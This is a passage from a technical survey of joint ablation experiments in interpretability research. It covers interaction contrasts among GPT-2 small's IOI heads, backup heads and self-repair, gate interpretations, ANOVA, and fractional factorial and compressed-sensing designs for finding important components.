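Pairs of heads are easier to interpret. In the 36 serially dependent pairs of IOI heads mentioned earlier, the cross-interactions range from −0.004 to −0.503. The largest in magnitude is between heads 8.6 and 5.5. Ablating head 5.5 reduces performance by 1.082 in the intact model and by 0.579 after head 8.6 is ablated, so head 8.6 accounts for about half of head 5.5's influence. The other S-Inhibition heads remain intact and carry the rest.

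One component can depend on some partners and overlap with others. In GPT-2 small's Greater-Than circuit, MLP 0 has negative cross-interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, which fits researchers' earlier description of the early MLP layers as a chain in which most layers rely on earlier ones. But MLP 2 partly duplicates the work of both its neighbours. Ablating MLP 1 lowers performance by 0.374, ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, and ablating both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The cross-interaction between MLPs 2 and 3 is also positive, at 0.134.

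### The backup heads

If a backup head matters mainly when the Name Movers fail, it should have a negative INT, and ablating it should reduce performance more once the Name Movers are ablated. The table gives the values needed to test both predictions. The last column adds each head's cross-interaction with the three Name Movers to its NIE.

| Backup head | PIE | INT | NIE, Name Movers intact | NIE, Name Movers ablated |
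|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.6 | 0.309 | −0.132 | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.1 | 0.257 | −0.146 | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.7 | 0.154 | 0.181 | 0.336 | 0.364 |
| 10.2 | 0.126 | −0.074 | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 9.0 | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 11.9 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.045 | 0.111 |
| 11.2 | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 | 0.237 |

Five of the eight heads have a clearly negative INT, but the two predictions often disagree. Head 10.10 has the most negative INT but hardly responds to the loss of the Name Movers. Head 11.2 has an INT near zero but responds the most, switching from lowering the logit difference to raising it.

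This is possible because INT compares only two states of the rest of the model, one entirely clean and one entirely corrupted. Neither row includes the state in which the Name Movers are ablated and everything else is clean. Head 11.2 has nearly the same effect in both rows but a quite different effect in that third state. An INT near zero is therefore not evidence that a component works independently of the others.

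### AND gates and OR gates

Heimersheim and Nanda had already warned that noising and denoising aren't symmetric. They describe noising as a test of whether an activation is necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore that behaviour. They illustrate the difference with logic gates. If an output needs both of two components (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. If either component is enough (an OR gate), corrupting only one has no effect, but restoring one brings the output back.

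*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third gate, the ADDER, whose inputs contribute separately. If a working AND or OR gate outputs 1 and each ADDER input contributes 1, the table for one input has these values.

| Gate | NIE (noising) | PIE (denoising) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

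Chen and colleagues use this pattern to sort the connections between components. They search for a circuit once by noising and once by denoising, then label a connection AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising finds it, and ADDER if both do. To check the labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND connections, removing two changed the model's output about as much as removing one. For OR connections, removing one changed little, and for ADDER connections, removing two changed much more than removing one. OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, whereas AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

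That is good evidence that the labels capture something real, but the labels also depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit has many more connections than the denoising one, some ADDER connections appear only in the larger circuit and get the label AND. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits about the same number of connections, though reporting INT itself avoids the cut-off.

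Several IOI heads fit no gate. With a perfect OR gate, noising has no effect, and with a leaky one, in which the backup compensates only partly, it has a small positive effect. Head 9.9 might be a leaky OR gate, but head 9.6 isn't, because corrupting it in a clean run improves the logit difference by 0.473. Some other part of the model, perhaps a counterweight, must overcompensate for it, but the four responses can't identify that part. Head 10.7 has a positive INT, as an AND gate would, but it is harmful in both rows, though less so when the rest of the model is clean.

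The sign of a cross-interaction is just as ambiguous. All eight pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a Negative Name Mover have positive values, up to 0.630 for heads 8.6 and 10.7. Backup pairs also have positive values, but these heads don't do the same job. Ablating head 10.7 raises the logit difference by 1.249 in the intact model and by only 0.619 once head 8.6 is ablated. A simple explanation is that head 10.7, like the Name Movers, depends on the S-Inhibition heads to direct its attention. Ablating a head that another head depends on reduces the second head's effect, whether that effect is helpful or harmful, but the cross-interaction has opposite signs in the two cases.

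A chain of components need not behave like an AND gate, although Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND gates can appear in transformers as serial dependence, such as a later head that relies on an earlier one. In the linear relay, where B copies A and the output is B, noising either component lowers the output by 1 and denoising either one raises it by 1. INT is therefore zero for both, even though the pair's cross-interaction is −1. Denoising B inserts an activation that already contains A's clean contribution, so A no longer has to be restored.

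Their toy example has this feature. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron acts as an AND gate on the copied "Nobel" and "Peace", and the head and the neuron form a chain.

### Diagnostic or nuisance?

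Vaidvanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT as a diagnostic and not try to eliminate it. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who object in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* to treating the quantity as a statistical nuisance. In one of their hypothetical examples, the interaction corresponds to a real feature of a disease. Acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer, but only if the reflux continues, because otherwise the inflammation heals.

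The IOI results support a modest form of this view. A noising sweep and a denoising sweep over GPT-2 small's 144 heads take 290 runs per prompt pair, including the two unpatched runs, while testing every pair of heads takes more than 10,000. The two sweeps are enough to identify heads whose scores depend heavily on the state of the rest of the model. Heads 9.9 and 8.6 would each look unimportant in one of the sweeps, but both can be identified by their large INT.

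INT is a much weaker guide to mechanism. It doesn't identify a component's partners. For example, head 9.9 has an INT of −2.281, but its cross-interaction with any single backup head is at most 0.146. Ikram and VanderWeele also simplify their examples by assuming that the exposure and the mediator never prevent the outcome. The IOI circuit violates the equivalent assumption because several of its heads lower the logit difference, so the same sign can mean redundancy in one pair and dependence in another.

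The roles used to interpret the IOI values also came from other work, Wang and colleagues' group ablations. The June version acknowledges that INT doesn't remove the need for such experiments and that it may be hard to interpret in circuits whose components lack distinct functions. In an unfamiliar circuit, a large INT for a component is a good reason to run joint ablations on it. The corrupted prompt should be reported with the INT value, because swapping two names instead of replacing them can remove most of the interaction.

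## What joint ablations have shown in trained models

Much of the interest in joint ablations comes from self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one. Well-known cases include the Backup Name Movers and the Hydra effect, and two studies from 2024 proposed mechanisms. McDougall and colleagues described copy suppression, in which a head lowers the logit of a token that earlier heads have promoted, and so suppresses it less when those heads are ablated. Rushing and Nanda traced part of self-repair to the normalisation step, which scales up what remains when an ablation shrinks the residual stream. These mechanisms explain why a single ablation may do little damage, and joint ablations measure the size of the resulting interaction.

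### Name Movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues (July 2026) zero-ablated GPT-2 small's three Name Movers and eight Backup Name Movers, separately and together, and let later heads recompute their outputs. They measured the logit difference on IOI prompts, averaged over four samples of 96 prompts. They report drops in this difference, and the table gives them as effects.

| Heads ablated | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Difference |
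|---|---|---|---|
| Three Name Movers | −0.30 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Eight backups | −0.37 | −0.30 | +0.07 |
| All eleven | −0.67 | −1.30 | −0.63 |

Effects nearly add within each group. Treating each group as one factor gives a four-run contrast of −1.30 + 0.28 + 0.30 = −0.72, and adding the two small differences within the groups gives the −0.63 in the last row. All the excess damage therefore comes from interactions between the groups. Ablating the Name Movers does 0.28 logits of damage with the backups intact and 1.00 with the backups ablated. Gong and colleagues describe a random set of the same size as approximately additive but give no figures for this control.

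Pairs of heads don't account for the whole −0.72. In their measurements, ablating one backup causes an average drop of 0.046 logits in the intact model and 0.102 after all three Name Movers are ablated. Over eight backups, this increase adds up to 0.45. The remaining −0.27 must come from sets that contain at least one Name Mover and at least two backups, so an analyst who tested only pairs would have underestimated the redundancy.

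The researchers also clamped the backups, as described earlier, by freezing them at their intact outputs while ablating the Name Movers. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to 1.72. The clamped contrast is 1.27 − 1.72 − 2.27 + 2.57 = −0.15, so about four fifths of the interaction comes from the backups changing their outputs. This split is approximate, because the 0.57 had a standard deviation of 0.09 across samples and the freezing covered only the last token position.

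Gong and colleagues' data fit poorly with their description of the backups as dormant. In the intact model, the eight heads already contribute 0.57 logits directly to the right name's lead, and this rises to 1.68 without the Name Movers. When they scaled the Name Movers down to zero in four equal steps, the average damage from ablating one backup rose almost linearly: 0.047, 0.062, 0.076, 0.090, 0.104. Ahmad and colleagues' account, in which backups are always active and respond linearly, predicts this pattern. The pattern doesn't rule out backups switching on abruptly, since averaging over eight heads and many prompts could smooth out separate jumps.

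### One contrast for every order of interaction

Gong and colleagues' search method, CoAx (conditional co-ablation), measures each head's effect twice, once in the intact model and once after ablating a chosen primary set P. For a head u, the change in effect is

[Y(P ∪ {u}) − Y(P)] − [Y({u}) − Y(∅)] = Σ m(R ∪ {u}), summed over all nonempty subsets R of P.

The left side is a four-run contrast that treats P as a single factor. The right side follows from writing each response as a sum of dividends. Every dividend that doesn't involve u cancels, and so does u's own single effect. With the three Name Movers as P, the remaining sum covers three pairs, three triples and one set of four. Measuring this sum for each of the other 141 heads takes 283 ablated runs over the prompts, compared with 567 for pairing each of those heads with each Name Mover separately.

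The terms in this sum can cancel. In the three-head example used for Yates's algorithm, head A has a dividend of −1.7 with B, zero with C and +1.6 with B and C together. If B and C are the primary set, the sum is −0.1, which would make A look almost independent of them.

The CoAx score measures how much u's effect grows after P is ablated. It is the squared size of u's effect after the ablation minus the squared size of its original effect, where size is based on changes in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. A head whose effect reversed direction but stayed the same size would therefore score zero.

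Gong and colleagues evaluated the ranking by the probability that a documented backup ranks above another head. This was 0.94 for CoAx and 0.60 for single ablations, though only four of CoAx's top eight heads were documented backups. When the researchers replaced the Name Movers with three other ablated heads, matched for damage, change in output and depth, the probability fell to about 0.40. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are ablated, not just on how much damage the ablation does. Normalisation doesn't explain the result either, because the backups kept 81% of their growth when the researchers fixed the normalisation scale. Using only the pair terms lowered the probability from 0.941 to 0.927, so the higher-order terms matter little for finding these backups, although those terms do add to the joint damage.

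The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, Gong and colleagues ablated four induction heads together with ten heads that CoAx selected. This always did more damage than ablating the induction heads with ten random heads. But they didn't subtract the damage from ablating the ten selected heads alone, so this comparison doesn't establish an interaction. In three of the eight models, ten heads selected by their single effects did more damage than the ten that CoAx selected.

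### Redundancy and synergy as extremes

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that summarising a pair of components by one signed number mixes up redundancy and synergy. They used mean ablation to run all 1,024 ablation patterns of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, on five samples of 30 prompts each. The ten heads were the three Name Movers, the four S-Inhibition heads, and one head each from the Induction, Duplicate Token and Previous Token groups. The backup Name Movers were left intact.

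For each head, they measure how much restoring it raises the logit difference in each of the 512 states of the other nine. Let π be the gain when the other nine are all ablated. The head's gain then has three parts:

- unique = smallest gain
- redundant = π − smallest gain
- synergistic = largest gain − π.

For S-Inhibition head 8.6, the smallest gain is 0.320, π is 0.467 and the largest gain is 1.815. The largest gain therefore splits into parts of 0.320, 0.147 and 1.348.

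For each pair of heads, the researchers compute the four-run contrast in all 256 states of the other eight heads. The pair's synergy is the largest positive contrast, and its redundancy is the absolute value of the most negative contrast. By these definitions, the invented relay pair is synergistic and the backup pair is redundant.

| Pairs of heads | Number of pairs | Mean synergy | Mean redundancy |
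|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-Inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Two Name Movers | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Name Mover and S-Inhibition | 12 | 0.203 | 0.166 |
| Two S-Inhibition heads | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate Token and Previous Token | 1 | 0.024 | 0.067 |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Many of these interactions are small or mixed. Synergy exceeds redundancy in 35 of the 45 pairs. It also exceeds redundancy on average among pairs within a group, although the paper's text describes those pairs as mainly redundant. Extending the analysis to 26 heads, including three outside Wang and colleagues' circuit, gives 204 pairs with more synergy than redundancy and 121 with the reverse.

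In that extension, redundancy exceeds synergy by 0.877 on average for pairs of a Negative Name Mover and an S-Inhibition head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' contrasts for such pairs are also negative, probably because of serial dependence, so "redundant" is a misleading label for these pairs.

Extremes also depend on the experiment's design. Adding components adds states to search, so the largest gain can only stay the same or rise. The largest gain for Induction head 5.5 is 1.508 in the ten-head experiment and 3.373 in the 26-head one. π measures the effect of restoring one head when the other nine are ablated, whereas the standard ablation sweep removes one head from the intact model. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that single-head patching misses heads such as 9.9, whose π is −0.052, but a small π doesn't show that the standard sweep would miss the head.

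### Does a complete ANOVA table answer the objection?

Aghilar and colleagues prove their point with a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of three random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Ablating any of the bits, by replacing it with a random one, makes the average output 1/2. When the correct output is 1, the average is therefore 1 with no bits ablated and 1/2 with any ablated. With the fully ablated model as the anchor, the triple has a dividend of 1/2. Each pair has a dividend of zero and a Shapley interaction index of 1/4, and neither score is enough to tell that the model needs all three bits.

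A complete ANOVA table does show it. The next table gives the coefficients β at p = 1/2 for this model and for the earlier example of three interchangeable heads.

| Term | Three necessary bits | Three interchangeable heads |
|---|---|---|
| Each single component | −1/16 | −3/8 |
| Each pair | +1/16 | −3/8 |
| All three | −1/16 | −3/8 |

The signs of the coefficients alternate when the model needs every component and stay the same when any one component is enough. The variance shares are identical in the two columns, so the table has to include the signed coefficients to distinguish these cases.

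Opposite interactions in different states can also cancel in a single pair score. Suppose the contrast between heads A and B is +1 with head C intact and −1 with C ablated. The pair's coefficient is zero at p = 1/2. But the triple's dividend is −2, so the conversion formula gives c_AB(p) = 1 − 2p, which recovers +1 at p = 0 and −1 at p = 1. A complete table of responses determines the contrast for every pair in every state, and therefore all of Aghilar and colleagues' scores. Those scores are too few to recover the table, since ten heads have 1,024 responses but only 30 single-head scores and 90 pair scores.

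The paper classifies functional ANOVA as an observational method and its own method as interventional. The observational label doesn't apply to ANOVA over ablation patterns, which an analyst could compute from the same 1,024 sets of runs.

Cancellation within one contrast is harder to detect. Two heads might back each other up in one part of a task, which contributes −1 to the contrast, and depend on each other in another part, which contributes +1. If this happens in every state, the total response is additive, and neither ANOVA nor the unique, redundant and synergistic scores can reveal the interactions. The analyst would need a separate metric for each part of the task. If the two interactions occur on different prompts, keeping a separate table for each prompt is enough.

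### Feature triplets in a single-cell model

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene-activity data from about 100 million cells. The components were learned features of the residual stream, grouped into eight triplets with one feature each from layers 0, 5 and 11. Seven triplets each came from a single biological pathway, and the eighth combined two.

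For each triplet, Kendiukhov ran the intact model and all seven ablation combinations on 200 cells, setting the ablated features to zero. The responses were the activations of features at layer 17. Cohen's d, the change in a feature's mean activation divided by its standard deviation, measured each effect. The three-way ratio was

|d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|).

This ratio averaged 0.59 for the triplets from one pathway and was 0.56 for the mixed triplet, so sub-additivity (a joint effect smaller than the sum of the individual effects) wasn't specific to shared pathways. Of 5,000 combinations of a triplet and a layer-17 feature, 4,703 were sub-additive, 290 additive and 7 super-additive. An earlier companion study by Kendiukhov found a median ratio of 0.74 for 20 pairs of features, none of them super-additive.

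Kendiukhov concludes that redundancy deepens with the order of interaction. But the three-way ratio would fall below the pairwise one even without any three-way interaction, because a triplet contains three pairs. If all the effects have the same sign and every pair has a ratio of 0.74, each pair's dividend is −26% of the sum of its two single effects. Each feature belongs to two pairs, so the three dividends add up to −52% of the sum of the three single effects. Pair interactions alone would therefore give a three-way ratio of 0.48.

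The observed 0.59 implies a three-way dividend of about +11%, which partly offsets the negative pairwise dividends. The same calculation gives positive three-way dividends for all eight triplets, from 3% to 15%. A relay produces alternating signs, and so do overlapping components when ablating any one of them does most of the joint damage. This pattern is a poor fit for the IOI backups, where the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages. The features come from successive layers, so some of the sub-additivity may reflect serial dependence rather than duplicated information.

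The ratio also exaggerates sub-additivity when effects have opposite signs. For example, effects of +1 and −1 that add exactly have a joint effect of zero, so their ratio is zero. Noise also makes effects look more sub-additive, because the denominator adds three absolute values and the numerator has only one. The finding that almost nothing is super-additive is more reliable than the exact ratios, but it doesn't rule out three-way interactions.

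### A nested set of neurons

A study that ablates many components together can leave it unclear whether their effects add if it doesn't report the sum of the single effects. In *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026) altered up to 32 MLP neurons together in six medical language models. They set all of a neuron's output weights to the same magnitude and kept their signs, rather than switching the neuron off. They then measured the difference between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

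Their results still allow a one-sided test. If the top-ranked neuron has the largest single effect on the test questions, the single effects of eight neurons can't sum to more than eight times that effect. In MedGemma, altering the top neuron lowered the lead by 0.036 and altering the top eight lowered it by 0.432. The joint drop exceeds the limit of 8 × 0.036 = 0.288, which suggests that it was super-additive. In the other five models, the joint drop was below the limit, so the effects could be additive, sub-additive or super-additive. In AlphaMed-8B, for example, the joint drop was 1.678 and the limit was 6.104.

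### Comparing the results

| Study | Components | Replacement | Metric | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 11 heads in two groups | Zero | Logit difference | Excess damage between groups, near additivity within them |
| Aghilar and colleagues | 10 heads | Mean | Logit difference | Both signs, with synergy larger in 35 of 45 pairs |
| Kendiukhov | 8 triplets of features | Zero | Cohen's d | Sub-additive in 94% of cases |
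| Shreyas and colleagues | Up to 32 neurons | Altered weights | Lead over the strongest wrong answer | Probably super-additive in one model, unclear in five |

Much of the disagreement comes from which components each study ablated. Gong and colleagues ablated heads together with their known backups and found more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Kendiukhov ablated features from successive layers together and found sub-additive effects, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did for all 36 of their serially dependent pairs. None of these studies reports interaction contrasts for a random sample of pairs, so they don't show how common either kind of interaction is in a whole network.

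Letting other heads recompute their outputs after an ablation affects the measured interactions as much as the selection of heads does. When Gong and colleagues clamped the backup heads, holding their outputs fixed, the interaction contrast shrank from −0.72 to about −0.15. Kadu and colleagues' clamped contrasts between S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers were also small. The interactions in GPT-2 small therefore seem to come mostly from heads responding to one another rather than from how their fixed outputs combine.

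Interaction sizes aren't comparable across all four studies. A contrast in Cohen's d can't be converted to logits, and zero and mean ablation remove different amounts of signal. Even the two IOI studies report different quantities, because Gong and colleagues measure their contrast from the intact model, while Aghilar and colleagues take extremes over many states.

Evidence on whether interactions shrink at higher orders is limited. In Geneformer, the estimated three-way dividend is about a fifth as large as the pair dividends combined. In the IOI circuit, pair terms are nearly enough to identify the backups, but larger sets contribute at least 0.27 of the 0.72 logits of excess damage between the groups. Aghilar and colleagues' 1,024 responses are enough to divide the variance among all ten orders, but their published scores cover only single heads and pairs.

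## Designs that need fewer runs

A complete table for ten heads takes 1,024 ablation patterns per prompt, which is practical for a small model. But GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Measuring every dividend up to the third order would take 497,785 runs per prompt and would still miss a group of four interchangeable heads. Statisticians solve this problem in field trials by running a chosen fraction of the combinations. A fraction can't determine every effect, so each design saves runs by assuming that certain effects are small.

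### Half the table

In an experiment on three heads, A, B and C, each head's code is +1 when it is ablated and −1 when it is intact. A half-fraction runs only the four patterns in which the product of the three codes is +1. Statisticians write this rule as I = ABC, where I is a column of +1s, and call it the defining relation. Multiplying both sides by A gives A = BC, because the square of any code is 1. A's code therefore equals the product of B's and C's codes in all four patterns. This makes A's main effect and the interaction of B and C aliases, meaning that no analysis of these runs can separate them.

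The three interchangeable heads from the section on dividends show how much this matters. The logit difference is 0 when all three are ablated and 3 otherwise.

| Runs | Patterns | Responses | Apparent effect of each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| I = ABC | A; B; C; ABC | 3, 3, 3, 0 | −1.5 |
| I = −ABC | None; AB; AC; BC | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 |
| Both halves | All eight | | −0.75 |

On Yates's scale, each main effect and each pair interaction is −0.75. The half with I = ABC estimates the sum of a main effect and the interaction between the other two components, which is −1.5. The other half estimates their difference, which is 0. An experimenter limited to four runs might well choose this second half, which contains the intact model, and would then detect no effect. Running both halves separates the main effect from the interaction, because the average of the two estimates is the main effect and half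 their difference is the interaction.

In a fractional factorial design, the experimenter chooses which effects are confounded. Single-component patching has blind spaces for a similar reason, but its confounding comes from the network's connections. A fraction's resolution, which is the number of letters in the shortest term of its defining relation, helps the experimenter choose.

| Resolution | Example | Runs | Aliases of a main effect | Aliases of a pair interaction |
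|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | I = ABC | 4 of 8 | Pairs | Main effects |
| IV | I = ABCD | 8 of 16 | Triples | Other pairs |
| V | I = ABCDE | 16 of 32 | Sets of four | Triples |

A resolution IV design can still give misleading results when components are redundant. Suppose a fourth head, D, does nothing. With I = ABCD, the only pattern that ablates A, B and C also ablates D, so all four heads have an apparent effect of −0.75. One extra run that ablates A, B and C but leaves D intact would show that D isn't needed for the drop.

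For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the smallest standard resolution V fraction has 1,024 runs instead of the full factorial's 67 million. But these designs ablate each component in half of the runs, which fixes the ablation probability p at 1/2, so most runs still measure a badly damaged network.

### Five architecture switches

Fractions are especially useful when each run means training a model. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, tested five changes to a language model with about 51.5 million active parameters:

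- G: a gate on the output of attention, with narrower MLPs to keep the active size similar.
- M: the Muon optimiser.
- S: extra normalisation.
- E: mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many small sub-networks.
- H: a hybrid that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet.

The defining relation I = GMSEH selected 16 of the 32 configurations. Sengupta trained each with two random seeds and measured validation loss in nats, where lower is better. The main effects were −0.098 for E, −0.051 for M, −0.037 for H, −0.019 for S and +0.002 for G. Six of the ten pair contrasts exceeded the noise margin of 0.0043, but the largest, between M (Muon) and H (the hybrid), was 0.0122. Sengupta concludes that the gains mostly combine. The contrast between M and H is aliased with the three-way interaction of G, S and E. If that interaction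 is negligible, Muon lowers the loss by 0.063 without the hybrid and by 0.038 with it.

One run outside the fraction allows a check on that assumption. The all-off baseline has a product of −1, so it isn't among the 16 configurations, but Sengupta trained it separately. Adding the gate to it lowered the loss by 0.019 with the first seed. If no interaction involved three or more switches, the contrasts from that seed would predict a change of

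0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007,

which is the gate's main effect minus its four pair contrasts. The prediction is wrong by about 0.020 nats, nearly four times the standard deviation expected from Sengupta's estimate of run-to-run noise. Higher-order interactions involving the gate, their aliases or both therefore seem to add up to more than any single pair contrast. This hardly affects the case for mixture-of-experts layers, but it weakens the reading of individual pair contrasts.

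These switches also differ from ablations because each configuration is a newly trained network. When a part is missing from the start, a small effect means that other parts can learn to do its work. Ablation leaves the other weights unchanged, so a small effect there means that the trained network already has a substitute or doesn't use the part. The same part could be dispensable in one experiment and essential in the other. Averages over configurations are also easier to defend for retrained models, because somebody might deploy any of the 32.

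A resolution IV fraction leaves more ambiguity because it cannot separate some two-factor interactions from each other. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, tested four additions to a coding agent that writes input files for a physics simulator: document retrieval (R), a check that runs whenever the agent tries to stop (S), a validator that the agent can call while working (X) and a memory sheet (M). They ran eight of the 16 combinations. Retrieval lowered the validation score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.037, and the other main effects were between −0.008 and +0.011. Their scores also give an interaction contrast of −0.010 for R and S, about as large as the smaller main effects, but the interaction between X and M has the same contrast.

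Ho and colleagues then ran S, X and M together, which they describe as the best combination predicted from the main effects. It scored 0.911, compared with 0.921 for X and M alone, a difference within the variation between runs. But the main effect of S was slightly negative, so the combination with the best predicted score was X and M alone, which the fraction already included.

### Plackett-Burman designs and fold-over

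Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published a family of designs in 1946 that test up to N − 1 factors in N runs, where N is a multiple of four. The 12-run design tests up to 11 components. The first run ablates components 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10. Each of the next ten runs shifts the previous set by one component, with 1 following 11, and the last run leaves everything intact. Every component is ablated in six runs and intact in the other six.

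Suppose components 1, 2 and 3 are the interchangeable heads and the other eight do nothing. Only one run ablates all three heads, so it gives 0 and the other eleven runs give 3. That run also ablates components 7, 9 and 10, so they get the same score as the three heads even though they do nothing.

| Components | 12 runs | 24 runs, with fold-over | True main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 |
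| 7, 9, 10 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 5, 8 | +0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 4, 6, 11 | +0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |

Fold-over repeats the design with every switch reversed. This changes the sign of each component's code but not the sign of a product of two codes, so pair interactions cancel out of the main-effect estimates. The estimate for each of the three heads is then correct, at −0.75. Three-way products do change sign, so each inert component's estimate still includes a third of the triple's effect.

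A sweep of single ablations on the same 11 components also takes 12 runs. Adding all 55 pairs would bring the total to 67, and every run would still give 3. A Plackett-Burman design has the advantage over these sweeps of measuring each component while many others are missing.

### Screening groups

An experimenter can also treat groups of components as factors, then test individual components only within the groups that matter. Dividing GPT-2 small's 144 heads into 12 groups of 12 reduces the sweep to 12 ablated runs, but these runs can still miss redundancy. If the groups are random, three interchangeable heads have a 0.5% chance of all being in the same group. Testing every pair of groups gives a 22% chance that some run ablates all three heads. Testing every triple of groups guarantees such a run and takes 220 runs, compared with 487,344 for every triple of individual heads, but each run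 ablates 36 heads.

Starting from the fully ablated model makes redundancy easier to find. Restoring any group that contains one of the interchangeable heads returns the logit difference to 3, so 12 runs locate all the relevant groups, however many heads are interchangeable. This reverse screen misses heads that work in series, because a restored head lacks the input it needs while the heads before it are still ablated. The two screens have different weaknesses, and running both takes only 26 runs, including the intact and fully ablated models.

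Grouping components can also hide effects with opposite signs. Grouping GPT-2 small's heads by layer would put Name Mover head 10.0 and Negative Name Mover head 10.7 in the same group, where their contributions could partly cancel.

Group size also involves a compromise, because a small group can miss much of an effect and a large one locates it only roughly. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested how well models use a repeated block of random tokens. Ablating the five heads with the strongest induction pattern removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of repetition, depending on the model, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large. In Pythia-2.8B, ablating a larger "community" of heads removed 97.1% of the benefit, while ablating the same number of heads from outside it removed 2.9%. This is strong evidence that the community matters, but it contains 443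 of the model's 1,024 heads, so most of the work of locating the behaviour remains.

### Sparsity, hierarchy and heredity

Analysts usually justify a fractional design with one or more of three assumptions. Effect sparsity means that only a few effects are large. Effect hierarchy means that low-order effects tend to be larger than high-order effects. Effect heredity means that an interaction occurs only when some or all of its lower-order effects are present. Whether redundant components satisfy these assumptions depends on how the analyst defines the effects.

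| Assumption, for three interchangeable heads | Dividends from the intact model | ANOVA at p = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | Holds: one of seven effects is nonzero | Fails: all seven are equally large |
| Hierarchy | Fails: only the triple has an effect | Borderline: all orders are equally large |
| Heredity | Fails: no single or pair effect | Holds: every lower-order effect is present |

A search that starts from the intact model and keeps only components that have an effect when ablated alone would therefore never find the triple. The same search at p = 1/2 would find it, because each head has a main effect of −0.75. Heredity can also fail at p = 1/2, as in the earlier example where two heads have opposite interactions that cancel when averaged over the state of a third.

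Assuming sparsity also becomes harder to defend as redundancy grows. Ten interchangeable heads have one nonzero dividend when measured from the intact model. At p = 1/2 they have 1,024 coefficients, including the constant, and all but the constant have a magnitude of 0.003.

Sengupta's study shows how assuming sparsity can go wrong. With only one seed, the 16 responses give 16 coefficients and leave no data for estimating noise. Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which infers noise from the spread of the estimated effects by assuming that most are inactive. It implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 nats between runs, but repeated runs gave 0.0036. Lenth's estimate was too high because much of the spread came from real effects.

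In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested heredity, which they call hierarchy, on interactions between input features. They estimated the ANOVA coefficients at p = 1/2 for 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. They then took the sets of features with the largest coefficients and dropped one feature from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. This is good evidence of heredity for words and image patches, but they didn't run the same test on attention heads.

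### Random patterns and sparse regression

For hundreds of components, researchers more often draw ablation patterns at random and fit a regression to the responses. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that a model needs for tasks such as arithmetic and coding. In each pattern they zero-ablated a small share of heads, chosen so that every head was ablated about equally often, and measured accuracy. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which penalises the size of the coefficients and sets many of them to zero, and treated interactions as noise. If only k of N heads matter and their effects add, compressed sensing theory suggests that roughly k log(N/k) patterns are enough.

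In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, 100 ablation patterns were enough to find five heads whose joint ablation lowered accuracy on the maths benchmark GSM8K by 48.4 percentage points. Ranking heads by single ablations took 1,024 evaluations and gave a drop of 47.9 points. A greedy search that chose the heads one by one took 5,120 evaluations and gave a drop of 55.4 points. Ablating five random heads lowered accuracy by about 6 points.

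The saving is less certain than this comparison suggests. Bair and colleagues recommend trying every combination of three pattern counts and three ablation rates, then keeping the best. If each combination uses new patterns, this takes 1,800 evaluations, more than ablating each head once. The selected heads also vary. Averaged over three seeds, 100 patterns recovered a third of the top five heads from the single-ablation ranking, and 300 patterns recovered 53%. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the order of the rest hardly matters.

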